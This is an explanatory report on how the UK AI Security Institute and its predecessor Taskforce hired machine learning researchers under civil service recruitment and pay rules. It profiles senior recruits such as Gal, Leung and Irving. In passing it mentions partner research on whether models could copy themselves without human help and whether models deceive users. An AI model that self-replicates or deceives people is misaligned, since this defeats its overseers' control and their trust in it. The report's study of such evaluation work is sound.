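# How the UK AI Security Institute recruited machine learning researchers into government

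## The institute and the ordinary rules for hiring and paying civil servants

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. Its researchers test the most capable AI models, study the harm those models could do, and report to ministers and officials. Few people have the skills for this, and many of them work for frontier labs, the companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In June 2023 the department responsible for AI employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. By 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff, counting researchers and engineers but not policy and operations teams. A 2010 statute governs civil service hiring, and pay controls limit what the civil service can offer. AISI's growth depended on what these rules allowed and on the exceptions it obtained.

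### From Taskforce to institute

In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million to spend. (A foundation model is a large AI model that developers can adapt to many tasks, such as the one behind ChatGPT.) Ministers placed the Taskforce in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had created two months earlier, and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023. It became the AI Safety Institute in November, the month of the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) presented the institute as the next step after the Taskforce.

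Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the institute's present name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that AISI would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and leave bias and freedom of speech to other parts of his department.

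The institute's main work is evaluation, the thorough testing of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The founding paper listed four areas for the first tests: abilities that could help an attacker, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and the danger that people lose control of a system. The institute's researchers test leading models before and after companies release them. By mid-2026 the institute also listed research on alignment (whether AI systems behave as intended) and on ways to oversee systems that do not.

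AISI is not a regulator, and DSIT said from the start that the institute would not certify any model as safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. Any influence it has on a lab therefore depends largely on the quality of its findings, and so on who does the testing. The founding paper justified employing experts directly on the grounds that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, that nobody outside could verify the results, and that tests bearing on national security require sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

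On 22 July 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, divided DSIT's functions among other departments, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, specified that it would sit in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new body that brings together Number 10 and the core of the Cabinet Office. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee addressed its letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), to the AI minister at the Cabinet Office and at a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

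AISI is almost certainly now in the Cabinet Office. The page on which its directors published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 30 November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still has a footer that places AISI in DSIT, but the government's announcement is better evidence. The same reorganisation created an AI Taskforce, under Lord Vallance, to set overall strategy. It is a different body from the Taskforce of 2023, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) treats it as separate from AISI.

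The change of parent department matters in practice because each department has its own pay scales. Nearly all the hiring between 2023 and 2026 took place while DSIT was the parent. In September Koopman reported that some former DSIT staff were still waiting to learn where they would work.

AISI has remained part of a government department, so it is legally bound by the civil service rules on recruitment. *Civil service workforce* (2023), a report by Parliament's spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, counts the employees of departments and their executive agencies as civil servants but excludes those of non-departmental public bodies, which operate at arm's length from ministers. The recruitment rules would not have bound AISI if ministers had set it up at arm's length, as they did with the research funder ARIA.

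### Appointment on merit

Until the mid-nineteenth century, many British officials owed their posts to personal connections. *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service* (Romeo, 2026), a lecture by the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service, traces the modern system to the Northcote–Trevelyan report of 1854, which recommended recruitment by examination and promotion on merit. Section 10 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* now requires departments to select outsiders "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition". The Act allows exceptions, which the Civil Service Commission regulates.

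The Commission is a regulator independent of both ministers and the civil service. It dates from the nineteenth century, as the Institute for Government's *Civil service recruitment* explains, and the 2010 Act gave it a statutory footing and a duty to publish Recruitment Principles that departments must follow. The Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* defines the terms in the legal phrase. Merit means the job goes to the best available person, judged against the department's published criteria. Fair means assessment is objective, impartial and consistent across candidates. Open means the department advertises the post publicly and anyone can apply.

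A panel of at least two people runs each competition, chaired by a civil servant or, for the most senior posts, by one of the Commissioners. The chair approves the criteria, timetable and pay before the job is advertised. The panel then decides which candidates could do the job and ranks them, and the department must offer it to the top-ranked candidate. If that person declines, the department can go down the list in order or close the competition. A minister with an interest in the post may meet the shortlisted candidates but may not sit on the panel or add or remove candidates. A technology secretary who wanted to recruit a particular researcher could encourage her to apply but do little else to help her.

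A civil service job advert must state the total remuneration, and the department may not appoint on materially different terms. To offer more than 20% above the advertised salary, it first needs the Civil Service Commission's approval. If the advert gave £70,000, the department could offer up to £84,000 without approval. The Commission considers whether advertising the higher figure would probably have drawn a wider and better field. This protects people who read the advert, thought the pay too low and never applied. It also means that a department cannot simply match a rival employer's offer late in the process.

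The Principles leave much else to departments. They state that there is no single right process, and they do not require an interview. They set no minimum advertising period, but an advert must run for a period suited to attracting a strong field in the relevant job market. A department could lawfully run a quick competition based on a coding test and a discussion of the candidate's research.

### Grades and pay scales

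Every civil service post has a grade. The lower grades run from administrative assistant through the executive officer grades to Grade 7 and Grade 6, which experienced managers and specialists usually hold. Above them is the senior civil service, with four pay bands that end with the permanent secretary, the official in charge of a department. Pay for the senior bands follows a central framework. Below that level, each department sets its own pay range for each grade. In *Civil Service workforce*, the Cabinet Office's 2024 reply to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, the government confirmed that departments control their own pay systems within cost limits issued centrally.

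Pay for the same grade differs between departments. The National Audit Office found that the environment department's maximum salary for higher executive officers, £32,803, was £1,601 below the tax authority's minimum for that grade. Measured in 2022 prices, the median Grade 6 salary also fell from £74,600 in 2013 to £67,700 in 2022.

The government's standard way of raising pay for technical staff is the digital, data and technology (DDaT) pay framework. A department that adopts it can pay specialists such as software developers and data scientists more than colleagues of the same grade, depending on how they score against a published list of skills for the role. The framework supplements the grade system, and pay still differs between departments. In March 2022 the median salary for digital staff at Grade 6 ranged from £60,400 at the environment department to £73,500 at the Home Office.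 Salaries have risen since, but these figures show roughly what an ordinary department paid a senior technical specialist shortly before the Taskforce began to hire.

Under Treasury guidance of January 2018, a department must also get approval from the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the minister in charge of public spending, for any salary of £150,000 a year or more. An ordinary Grade 6 post pays far less than that, but a salary meant to compete with a frontier lab's could easily reach it.

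### One application, from advert to first day

A hypothetical researcher has a doctorate, four years' experience at a frontier lab and an offer from another lab. She sees an advert, published on 1 March, for a Grade 6 machine learning post in an ordinary department.

An applicant first has to complete the application form. For some years departments have assessed candidates with a framework called Success Profiles. PoliticsHome's *Government To Overhaul Civil Service Recruitment* lists its five elements as ability, technical skill, behaviours, strengths and experience. Behaviours are defined ways of working, such as "working together" and "making effective decisions", and candidates typically describe an occasion when they showed each one, often in no more than 250 words. Departments choose which elements to test, so they can set a technical exercise. But a researcher whose record consists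 of papers and code may well find that most of the form is about other things. The civil service's leadership has come to a similar view. Markson's *Civil service recruitment* reported in July 2026 that Romeo planned to replace Success Profiles with a model that puts more emphasis on skills and expertise.

After the closing date, the panel sifts the applications, interviews a shortlist and ranks the candidates. If our researcher comes second, she gets no offer unless the winner declines, though the department may keep her on a reserve list for similar jobs for up to 12 months. If she comes first, the department checks her identity, right to work and employment history. The National Audit Office put the average time from publishing the advert to completing these basic checks at 100 calendar days, ranging from 84 at the fastest department to 122 at the slowest. At the average pace, her checks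 would be complete on 9 June.

Security vetting adds more time. Work with secret material generally requires Security Check clearance, which took 59 days on average. Developed Vetting, the highest of the main levels, took 171. If vetting starts only when the basic checks end, she gets her clearance on 7 August at the lower level or 27 November at the higher. She then has to work out her notice at the lab. These dates are rough, because only five of the 16 main departments could supply comparable vetting times and a department that starts vetting early would save some weeks.

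The candidate's decision also depends on salary. If the advertised salary were £73,500, the median at the best-paying department in the 2022 figures, and she asked for more to narrow the gap with a frontier lab, the department could offer up to £88,200 without the Commission's approval. Its own pay scale may well set a lower limit. A frontier lab would commonly offer someone with her record several times as much, partly in shares.

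A candidate who also had an offer from a lab would probably drop out. This is an inference from the timetable and the pay, not a count of actual withdrawals. Some researchers take a large pay cut for work they think is important, but the delay would lose some of them too. A lab can make an offer within weeks and ask for an answer soon after, while the department cannot tell her in April whether it will want her in June. To wait, she would have to turn down a definite job before the panel had ranked the candidates.

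Little of this delay comes from the 2010 Act. In 2024 the government adopted a narrower measure of hiring time, from the advert's closing date to the candidate's offer. *Civil Servants* (Gould, 2024), a written answer to Parliament, gave median times of between 25 and 69 days across the 17 main departments for posts up to Grade 6. These figures do not show that hiring had become faster since the National Audit Office's report, because the new measure starts later and stops earlier. But at least one department typically made offers less than four weeks after the closing date, under the same Act as the others.

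Administrative capacity explains some of the difference. Most departments rely on the Government Recruitment Service, a central unit that places adverts and can run whole competitions for them. In 2022 the Cabinet Office decided to cut the service's staff by 40% because it expected recruitment to fall. Recruitment did not fall as expected, and officials warned ministers that the service was at significant risk of failing by October 2023. In July 2023, as the Taskforce was looking for its first researchers, ministers agreed to rebuild the service.

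## The first team, June 2023 to January 2024

Nitarshan Rajkumar was the only frontier AI researcher among DSIT's 1,500 or so civil servants in June 2023. He had paused his doctorate in April to join the department. Ian Hogarth, who became chair of the Taskforce in June, credited him with three years of experience in frontier AI in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), published on 7 September. Rajkumar had earlier been a researcher at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and a software engineer at start-ups in San Francisco, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*. His title at the department was Senior Policy Adviser to the Secretary of State, and he worked on the AI Safety Summit and the national supercomputing programme as well as the Taskforce.

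Hogarth wrote that Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had recruited Rajkumar. This was probably loose wording, because ministers do not appoint ordinary civil servants. Donelan may have encouraged him to apply for an advertised post, or DSIT may have given him a short appointment by exception, which is lawful without open competition. Hogarth did not say which. Rajkumar's start date is also slightly uncertain. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that he had advised DSIT and its predecessor for two years when he left in August 2024, which would mean he started in 2022. He may have advised the government in a smaller role before he paused his studies.

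### An online form and two adverts

Hogarth was a technology investor who had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and he co-wrote an annual report on the state of AI. In its press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), the government promised him the "agility and delegated authority" of the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit that secured Britain's Covid vaccines. The job was unpaid, and he did it on top of his existing work. When the government announced his appointment on 18 June, Chloe Smith was technology secretary, covering Donelan's maternity leave. Donelan was back by September, and Hogarth credited her with pushing the department to employ more AI researchers.

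Hogarth began recruiting at once. He appealed on Twitter for AI specialists and safety researchers to get in touch, and linked to a short online form for expressions of interest. The form asked which technical projects the government most needed to carry out in the next few months to advance AI safety, and what the applicant wanted to do to move them forward. Someone unconnected to the Taskforce copied the appeal to an online forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, in a thread titled *UK Foundation Model Task Force* (2023). Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA and later the prime minister's joint representative for the summit, replied there on 18 June with the form's new address.

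Any department may collect expressions of interest, which are not job applications. The 2010 Act applies only when the department wants to appoint someone. The form gave Hogarth a list of willing people before formal recruitment began. To appoint any of them, DSIT would have had to advertise a job and run a competition, or find a lawful exception.

In *AI Safety Institute*, his third progress report, Hogarth (2024) recalled that he and Rajkumar were doing the hiring in July. On 12 September he told a House of Lords committee that the Taskforce had ten people "with real frontier expertise", from PhD level to professor, and that he expected to hire many more (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The first report from the Frontier AI Taskforce named five of the recruits' earlier workplaces, which were two companies that build AI (DeepMind and Microsoft), two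 AI safety non-profits (Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety), and a university AI safety research group (the Center for Human-Compatible AI). Hogarth did not break the team down by previous employer, so it is unclear how many came from a frontier lab.

Personal networks helped the team recruit. In the second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), published on 30 October, Hogarth thanked AI researchers who had been telling their contacts to join. The government could not match private pay, so he offered recruits the chance to build the first team in a G7 government able to evaluate frontier models. A recommendation from a respected colleague probably made that offer more persuasive. Civil service rules allow recruitment by word of mouth, provided the department also advertises the post and judges everyone by the same criteria. But a team that relies on contacts in a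 small field needs a proper competition more than most to show that it chose on merit.

By the end of October the Taskforce was also advertising on LinkedIn for senior research engineers and senior software engineers. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* reported that the research post called for excellent knowledge of training, fine-tuning and evaluating the latest machine learning systems, and the software post for substantial experience of building systems, including tools for the team's own researchers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Senior Research Engineer (AI Safety Institute)*, a later copy of the research advert from after the Taskforce became AISI, asked for at least four years' experience in a similar role in industry, open-source work or academia. Applicants had to commit to at least four days a week for at least six months,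 and could work remotely for part of the week. The advert also invited applications from people on loan from their employers.

These are unusual terms for a government job. A researcher could take leave from a lab or university, work in Whitehall through the winter and go back, which made joining a much smaller commitment. It also meant the team could lose people quickly.

The LinkedIn adverts could have met the legal test of openness, since anyone could see them and apply, but they do not show whether DSIT then ran panels and ranked the candidates. By January 2024 recruitment looked more conventional. The AI Safety Institute listed ten kinds of vacancy on its jobs page, from research scientist to chief information security officer, and directed applicants for all of them to Civil Service Jobs, the government's recruitment website. It kept the expression-of-interest form for people who were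 not sure where they would fit.

### Civil servants and partner organisations

The researchers needed people who knew how to get things done in government. Ollie Ilott had become director of the Taskforce by September 2023. He had been the prime minister's Deputy Principal Private Secretary, running the Downing Street office that handles domestic policy. Before that he had led the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team and worked on Brexit. Hogarth wrote that Ilott was known across government for recruiting and shaping teams, and thanked the prime minister for releasing him.

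Ilott's appointment is the easiest of the early ones to reconcile with the rules. He was already a civil servant, so he could move from Number 10 to DSIT without the competition required of outsiders, and the move could be quick because the prime minister wanted it. Nate Burnikell, the Taskforce's head of safety and now AISI's chief strategy officer, had a similar background. Both men had worked in units that the government set up in a hurry. Burnikell's official biography lists the Covid taskforce, a supply chains unit and the taskforce that set up the Homes for Ukraine scheme.

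Partner organisations provided a third group of people. In September Hogarth announced that Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, co-founders of the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, would join the Taskforce on secondment, while still employed by their own organisation. They would develop ways of evaluating the effects of frontier models on society. They are the only people identified as secondees in either of the 2023 reports.

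Most partners worked with the Taskforce from outside. ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic could copy themselves without human help, worked on risks just beyond the current frontier of AI. Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity company, put a former leader of safety evaluation at OpenAI in charge of its work with the Taskforce. By 30 October there were 11 partners, including Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their users. Some of this work was ordinary procurement. *Government Transformation Magazine report on our research for the Frontier Taskforce* (Carruthers, 2023) describes new contracts to study how AI could improve people's abilities in specialised fields and where existing safeguards are weak.

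This let the Taskforce start technical work before it had hired many people. It had to present demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress at the Bletchley summit on 1 November. Hogarth wrote that staff and partners had developed the underlying research together, so the demonstrations are not evidence of what the government's own employees could do alone.

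### Counting years of experience

Hogarth measured the team's growth by adding up its members' years of experience in frontier AI. The total was 3 years in June 2023, more than 50 after 11 weeks, 150 after 18 weeks and 168 in January 2024. He introduced the figure tentatively in the first report, with the words "If this is our metric". In the second he wrote that the Taskforce had promised to hold itself accountable by it, and in the third he called it the institute's core performance indicator. He did not define the measure in any of the three reports.

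Hogarth gave the Lords committee a headcount of ten, and in February 2024 he announced that AISI had taken on 23 technical researchers. In a written answer to Parliament, DSIT counted 14 researchers in the Taskforce. The website Parallel Parliament reproduces this answer without a date, but the answer uses the name Frontier AI Taskforce, so it dates from between early September and early November 2023, most likely October.

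| Date | Years of experience | Researchers | Years per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| September 2023 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| October 2023 | 150 | 14 | 10.7 |
| January to February 2024 | 168 | 23 | 7.3 |

An average of 7.3 years is high if "frontier AI" means work on the most capable models of the day. OpenAI released GPT-3, which showed how much scale could achieve, in 2020. Geoffrey Irving, a senior Google DeepMind researcher whose appointment Hogarth announced in the February report, had spent a total of eight years in machine learning. The average team member is unlikely to have had nearly that much frontier experience. The figure probably includes doctoral study and general machine learning research, which are relevant but not what most people would understand by "frontier AI".

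The October figure is harder to explain. If the Taskforce grew from 10 researchers to 14 while their combined experience rose from 50 years to 150, the four newcomers had an average of 25 years each, which is implausible. The written answer might date from September, and the team could have grown further before the second report. But even if all 23 of the researchers announced in February had already been in post, the October average would still have been 6.5 years. Most likely, the two figures covered different groups, and the years included senior academics and advisers whom DSIT did not count as researchers in the department.

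Hogarth's wording leaves open whether his later totals included part-time researchers. In the second report he started from one researcher employed "full time", but he gave the later totals for the "research team" without saying that everyone in it was full time. Yarin Gal, the first research director, kept his post at Oxford, and David Krueger of Cambridge was helping to plan the research programme before the summit. If the October total included people like them, Hogarth was comparing one full-time employee in June with a mixture of full-time and part-time people. The total may also have included secondees. In the same report, Hogarth counted staff and partners together when he wrote that they had published hundreds of papers, though he attributed the 150 years of experience to the team alone.

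The definition changed again in a Lords debate on 4 December 2023, when the minister said that senior officials had gone from three years of "PhD-level experience in AI safety" to 150 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The numbers were identical to Hogarth's, but AI safety is a narrower field than frontier AI. An engineer who had trained large models at Microsoft would have frontier experience but perhaps none in safety.

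Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, gave evidence beside Hogarth in September 2023 and said that talk of missing expertise left him "a little annoyed", because he had worked with government for seven years and was himself at the frontier of the technology. According to a later clarification in the transcript, this work was on advisory boards, one of them unpaid. He has a point about advice, since the government had access to much more knowledge of AI than Rajkumar's three years of experience. But an adviser who attends meetings cannot run weeks of tests on a model, and Hogarth's account of how few full-time technical staff the department had seems fair.

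Even a well-defined total of years of experience would have been a poor guide to what the team could do. Twenty-three people with a little over seven years each have 168 years between them, but so do three professors with 20 years each and 20 junior researchers who average 5.4. The second group would find it much harder to run a demanding set of experiments if the professors came in one day a week. The total also rises as people stay in post. A team of 14 to 23 people gains between 3.5 and 6 years of experience in three months, which could account for a fifth to a third of the increase from 150 to 168.

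The rise of 18 years is also a net figure, so it does not show how much experience arrived and how much left. During the same winter Krueger returned to academia, and AISI and Rumman Chowdhury, a research director whose appointment was announced in October, agreed to find other ways of working together. Hogarth reported both changes openly.

The measure was useful only for showing, in a form that ministers could repeat, that DSIT had gone from almost no technical knowledge of frontier AI to a good deal of it within months. The headcount supports that too, but it does not support Hogarth's claim in October that the "capacity" of the research team had tripled in seven weeks. The published headcounts show that the team had grown by 40%.

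### "The same rules as the rest of government"

Hogarth called the Taskforce "a start-up inside government". He also closed the first report with the statement that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government", and listed what he meant:

- The permanent secretary of DSIT was the Taskforce's accounting officer, the official who answers personally to Parliament for how public money is spent.
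- DSIT's ministers were accountable to Parliament for its work.
- Its spending would appear in DSIT's annual report and accounts.
- The Treasury's spending controls applied to it as they did to the rest of the department.
- Everyone it appointed had to comply with DSIT's normal policy on conflicts of interest.
- Everyone it appointed would come under the business appointment rules on leaving. These allow the government to delay or restrict some of the jobs that former officials take outside.

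The list covers money, accountability and conflicts of interest. One of its rules affects salaries, because the Treasury also controls very high pay. The list does not mention fair and open competition, the Civil Service Commission or the grade system.

The 2010 Act applied to DSIT's appointments whether or not Hogarth mentioned it, so the omission does not mean that the Taskforce broke those rules. He was probably answering the criticisms he expected. He was an investor in AI companies who had taken charge of £100 million of public money, and when he appeared before the Lords committee five days after the statement, its chair asked him how DSIT was managing his conflicts of interest. Hardly anyone was asking how he had hired his researchers. Readers checking whether the Taskforce followed normal procedure often find the statement first, but it is not evidence about recruitment.

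The speed of hiring suggests how the first team was recruited. Hogarth had ten people about 11 weeks after he started, a week less than the fastest department in the National Audit Office's figures typically took to get from advert to completed basic checks. Some of the ten may have accepted an offer but not yet begun work, since Hogarth wrote on 7 September that Gal "will join". DSIT may have run unusually fast competitions, which the rules permit. But the easiest way to bring in researchers at that speed was to borrow them from other employers or appoint them for a short period by exception.

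### What kind of contract they had

DSIT does not appear to have published a breakdown of the 2023 researchers by type of contract, either in answers to Parliament or in replies to freedom of information requests. The department's annual report and accounts, where Hogarth said the Taskforce's spending would appear, might include one, but accounts for a whole department may not separate out a team this small.

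Ministers' published statements suggest that they thought of the researchers as a separate group. On 19 September 2023, Donelan's department told MPs that the research team would sit "alongside a dedicated team of civil servants" (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023). Nine days later, Camrose described the Taskforce to the Lords as civil servants and a technical research team (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Both statements are compatible with a team of employees, secondees or a mixture, although their literal meaning is that the researchers were not civil servants. People in Whitehall often use "civil servants" to mean career officials, but a researcher whom DSIT employed directly on a one-year contract would also be a civil servant in law.

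The employment terms of a few people are clearer. Ilott and Burnikell were career officials, Siddarth and Huang were secondees, and Hogarth was an unpaid chair. UKTN described Rajkumar as leaving the civil service in 2024, so he was presumably an employee by then. Some partner organisations had commercial contracts. The terms for most of the 10 to 14 researchers, whose appointments matter most here, remain unclear.

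In spring 2024, shortly after this period, the AI Safety Institute publicly advertised a technical post, open at two levels of seniority, for 12 to 24 months. The advert listed three contract types: secondment, loan (a temporary move for an existing civil servant) and "Temporary (not fair and open)". Civil Service Jobs uses the last label for appointments by exception, which are made without the full statutory competition. None of the three offered an outsider a permanent contract.

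The earlier research engineer advert, which set a six-month minimum and invited secondees, fits the same pattern. Many of the first researchers were therefore probably on short contracts or secondments, and DSIT probably used the exceptions for some of them. This is an inference from later adverts and the speed of hiring. If it is right, DSIT did not break the rule on open competition, because the law includes the exceptions, but it hired some researchers without the competition that the law treats as normal.

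DSIT had to recruit the first team with the same powers as any other department. In 2024, after that team had started work, AISI approached the Civil Service Commission about its difficulties in recruiting machine learning researchers, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

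## Senior researchers from frontier labs and universities

DSIT did not name most of its first researchers, but it publicly named the senior ones, partly to attract more applicants. Between September 2023 and February 2024 it announced six people who took or were due to take leading research roles. Three came from universities, two from frontier labs, and one from an organisation she had co-founded.

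| Researcher | Previous job | Role | Time in government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | Associate professor, Oxford | Research Director | From September 2023; had left by November 2026 |
| David Krueger | Assistant professor, Cambridge | Consultant on the research programme | About six months, ending by February 2024 |
| Jade Leung | Governance lead, OpenAI | Chief Technology Officer from May 2024 | October 2023 to September 2026, then Vice-Chair |
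| Rumman Chowdhury | Chief executive, Humane Intelligence | Research Director (planned) | Announced October 2023; plan dropped by February 2024 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Team leader, Google DeepMind | Research Director, later Chief Scientist | April 2024 to 2026 |
| Chris Summerfield | Professor, Oxford | Research Director | Announced February 2024; still in post in autumn 2025 or later |

The rule on open competition applies to research directors as well as junior engineers. Hogarth's progress reports describe where the senior recruits had worked and what they would do, but not whether DSIT had advertised their posts or who else had applied. Some of these appointments probably relied on secondments or exceptions, as many appointments to the first team did, but there is little evidence on individual cases.

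### Academics with other commitments

Gal was the Taskforce's first Research Director. He led a machine learning group at Oxford and, according to Christ Church's *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce* (2023), was known for his work on Bayesian deep learning, which lets a neural network estimate how uncertain its answers are. He kept his university post, so the Taskforce had to share him with Oxford, but he would have been unlikely to resign a permanent job for a government unit less than three months old. Hogarth did not say how many days a week Gal would work in Whitehall.

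Gal probably left AISI between mid-2024 and mid-2026, and he already had a job to go back to. Hogarth listed him as one of three Research Directors in AISI's *Fourth progress report*, published in May 2024. AISI's later description of its leadership, written while Adam Beaumont was interim director between autumn 2025 and August 2026, includes Summerfield but not Gal. By November 2026, AISI's careers page called him "Former Research Director".

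Krueger's commitment was smaller from the start. He ran a research group at Cambridge on deep learning and alignment, and Computer Weekly described his Taskforce role as consultative. The stated plan was for him to help design the research programme before the Bletchley summit. In February 2024, Hogarth thanked him for "a brilliant six months" and said he was returning to academic work and AI safety advocacy. Hogarth only started in June 2023, so Krueger's six months ran at least some weeks past the summit. A department can pay a consultant without appointing them to the civil service, so the rule on open competition may never have applied to him.

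Chowdhury probably never started the job. She ran Humane Intelligence, had led the largest public exercise in finding faults in generative AI, at the DEF CON hacker conference, and before that had headed Twitter's machine learning ethics team. In October 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce listed her among the people it had "recruited", to work on safety infrastructure and the effects of AI on society. Three months later Hogarth described that announcement as being about her becoming a Research Director, and wrote that she and AISI would find other ways to collaborate, partly so that she could keep working on her other projects.

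Gal also had other projects, and the Taskforce had accommodated them. Hogarth did not explain why the same arrangement would not work for Chowdhury, and the words "in part" suggest that he left something out. He may have announced her before the two sides had agreed terms. The episode is a reason to treat announcements of senior recruits with some care, because at least one presented an intention as an appointment.

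On the day Hogarth reported this, he announced that Summerfield would lead the work on societal impacts, the area Chowdhury had been due to develop. Summerfield was a professor of cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour. His background was less obvious than Gal's, but AISI wanted to know how people change when they use AI systems, which takes experiments on people. AISI has since run large experiments on whether chatbots can persuade people and whether they misinform voters. Summerfield also knew the industry from working with DeepMind when it was a small start-up.

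Hogarth did not say whether Summerfield would keep his Oxford chair. Summerfield was still a Research Director at least a year and a half after the announcement, when AISI published the leadership text from Beaumont's time.

### Jade Leung

Leung was the first senior recruit to come directly from a frontier lab. She had a doctorate in AI governance from Oxford and had run research and partnerships at the Centre for the Governance of AI for nearly three years, according to UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to Prime Minister* (2025). She joined OpenAI in 2021 as an adviser on governance and policy and rose to lead that work. She worked there on the regulation of frontier AI, international governance and safety protocols for the company's next models before moving to the Taskforce in October 2023.

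She was therefore not a machine learning researcher in the usual sense, although AISI made her its Chief Technology Officer seven months after she arrived. She knew how a frontier lab decides that a model is safe enough to release, which few people outside the labs knew in 2023. Her background also raises the question of how independent a former employee can be when AISI tests her old company's models.

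In August 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, made Jade Leung his AI adviser. She was to report to him and to the technology secretary and to split her time between Downing Street and AISI, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI Adviser* (2025). Her predecessor, Matt Clifford, called the choice "a major upgrade on the last AI adviser". AISI now had a senior member of staff with direct access to the prime minister, but it lost half of her time, a loss that Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* noted that autumn. Ministers later thanked her for some work that had little to do with testing models, such as an AI agreement with Ukraine and the creation of AI Growth Zones across the country.

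On 23 September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that Leung would give up both posts at the end of the month because of "personal circumstances". She became Vice-Chair of AISI and security adviser to the new AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University. She had worked full time in government for just under three years. The Cabinet Office promised a new AI adviser to the prime minister "in due course" and did not mention a new Chief Technology Officer.

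### Geoffrey Irving's arrival

Irving was the recruit AISI most wanted to publicise. He had led the Reflection Team at OpenAI, which worked on the safety of language models, and then the Scalable Alignment Team at Google DeepMind. Researchers know him best for debate, a proposed method of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judges between them. The theory is that a flaw in an argument is easier to spot when an able opponent is trying to expose it.

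UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024) described him in February as still working at the company. He later wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he had left in December 2023 and started at AISI in April 2024. He spent the months between on family travel, walks around London and some mathematics. He does not attribute the gap to security checks or any restriction from his old employer. Slow government hiring would have mattered little to him because he wanted the time off, but a researcher who needed a salary in January might have taken another job.

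The best clue to how AISI recruited him is his account of a meeting he had while deciding whether to join. He asked what he would work on if other people were already covering evaluations. Someone asked what he thought, and he wrote a long list of topics on the whiteboard. An ordinary competition fixes its criteria in advance, which leaves little room for a candidate to define his own job. The meeting might have followed a competition for a loosely defined post, but it sounds more like AISI courting him in particular. The law permits that only if the department then holds a genuine competition or uses an exception.

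### His argument for joining

Irving published *Why I joined AISI* on the institute's website on 3 October 2024, six months after he started. By then he was Chief Scientist. The essay expands his earlier Twitter thread, and he wrote it because people kept asking him about the move, often while considering a similar one.

1. Researchers can probably find good ways to make advanced AI safe if they have enough time.
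2. They may not have enough. Every existing approach still has important conceptual or experimental milestones to pass before anyone can rely on it, and progress on problems that researchers have known about for years has been slow.
3. The companies are unlikely to slow down unprompted. Most of their staff and leaders mean well, but the market constantly pushes them towards speed.
4. Governments can help everyone coordinate on safer choices, provided they understand the risks, and technical researchers can give them that understanding.
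5. Few technical researchers work close to policy, and very few senior ones do. One more senior person therefore achieves more there than on a lab's safety team.

Irving's last argument is that moving to AISI was the better choice at the margin, though he says it would be bad if every safety researcher did the same. He reports that he consulted many people about the decision and that all but one thought AISI the better choice. He does not say who they were or how many, and he was perhaps less likely to ask people who thought the idea absurd. Still, the people he asked presumably knew both the field and him.

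The fourth step matters most, because informing a government achieves nothing if the government then does nothing. Irving's evidence in 2024 was the commitments that countries and companies had made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits. He had some part in the Seoul commitments, as colleagues asked him to check their technical wording in his first few days at AISI. In 2026, he added the attention that the British and other governments had given to AISI's tests of Mythos, an Anthropic model. He also said that much more went on behind the scenes, which outsiders cannot check. The examples they can check show governments listening to technical advice, but the argument depends on governments getting companies to act more cautiously than they otherwise would.

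Irving, who had led teams at two frontier labs, also gives a more personal reason. Safety research inside a lab makes AI safer, but it also speeds up AI progress, because a company can do more with a system it can control. He thinks such work is still justified in many cases, but he found the tradeoff uncomfortable to live with every day and was relieved to do work he was confident was good overall.

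A researcher with no interest in policy would find the numbered argument weak. She might accept that safety research is too slow and decide to stay where she is and do more of it. The shortage of senior people near policy would not concern her. Irving's discomfort could well move her, and so could his praise of his colleagues and their lunchtime conversations, but a university or a non-profit could also offer good colleagues and conversation. The essay gives her some reason to leave a lab but hardly any to choose AISI over other employers outside the labs.

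According to its careers page, the AI Security Institute (AISI) offers researchers access to several companies' models before release, plenty of computing power, freedom from product pressure, and opportunities to publish. Few universities could match that access to models.

### His second thoughts

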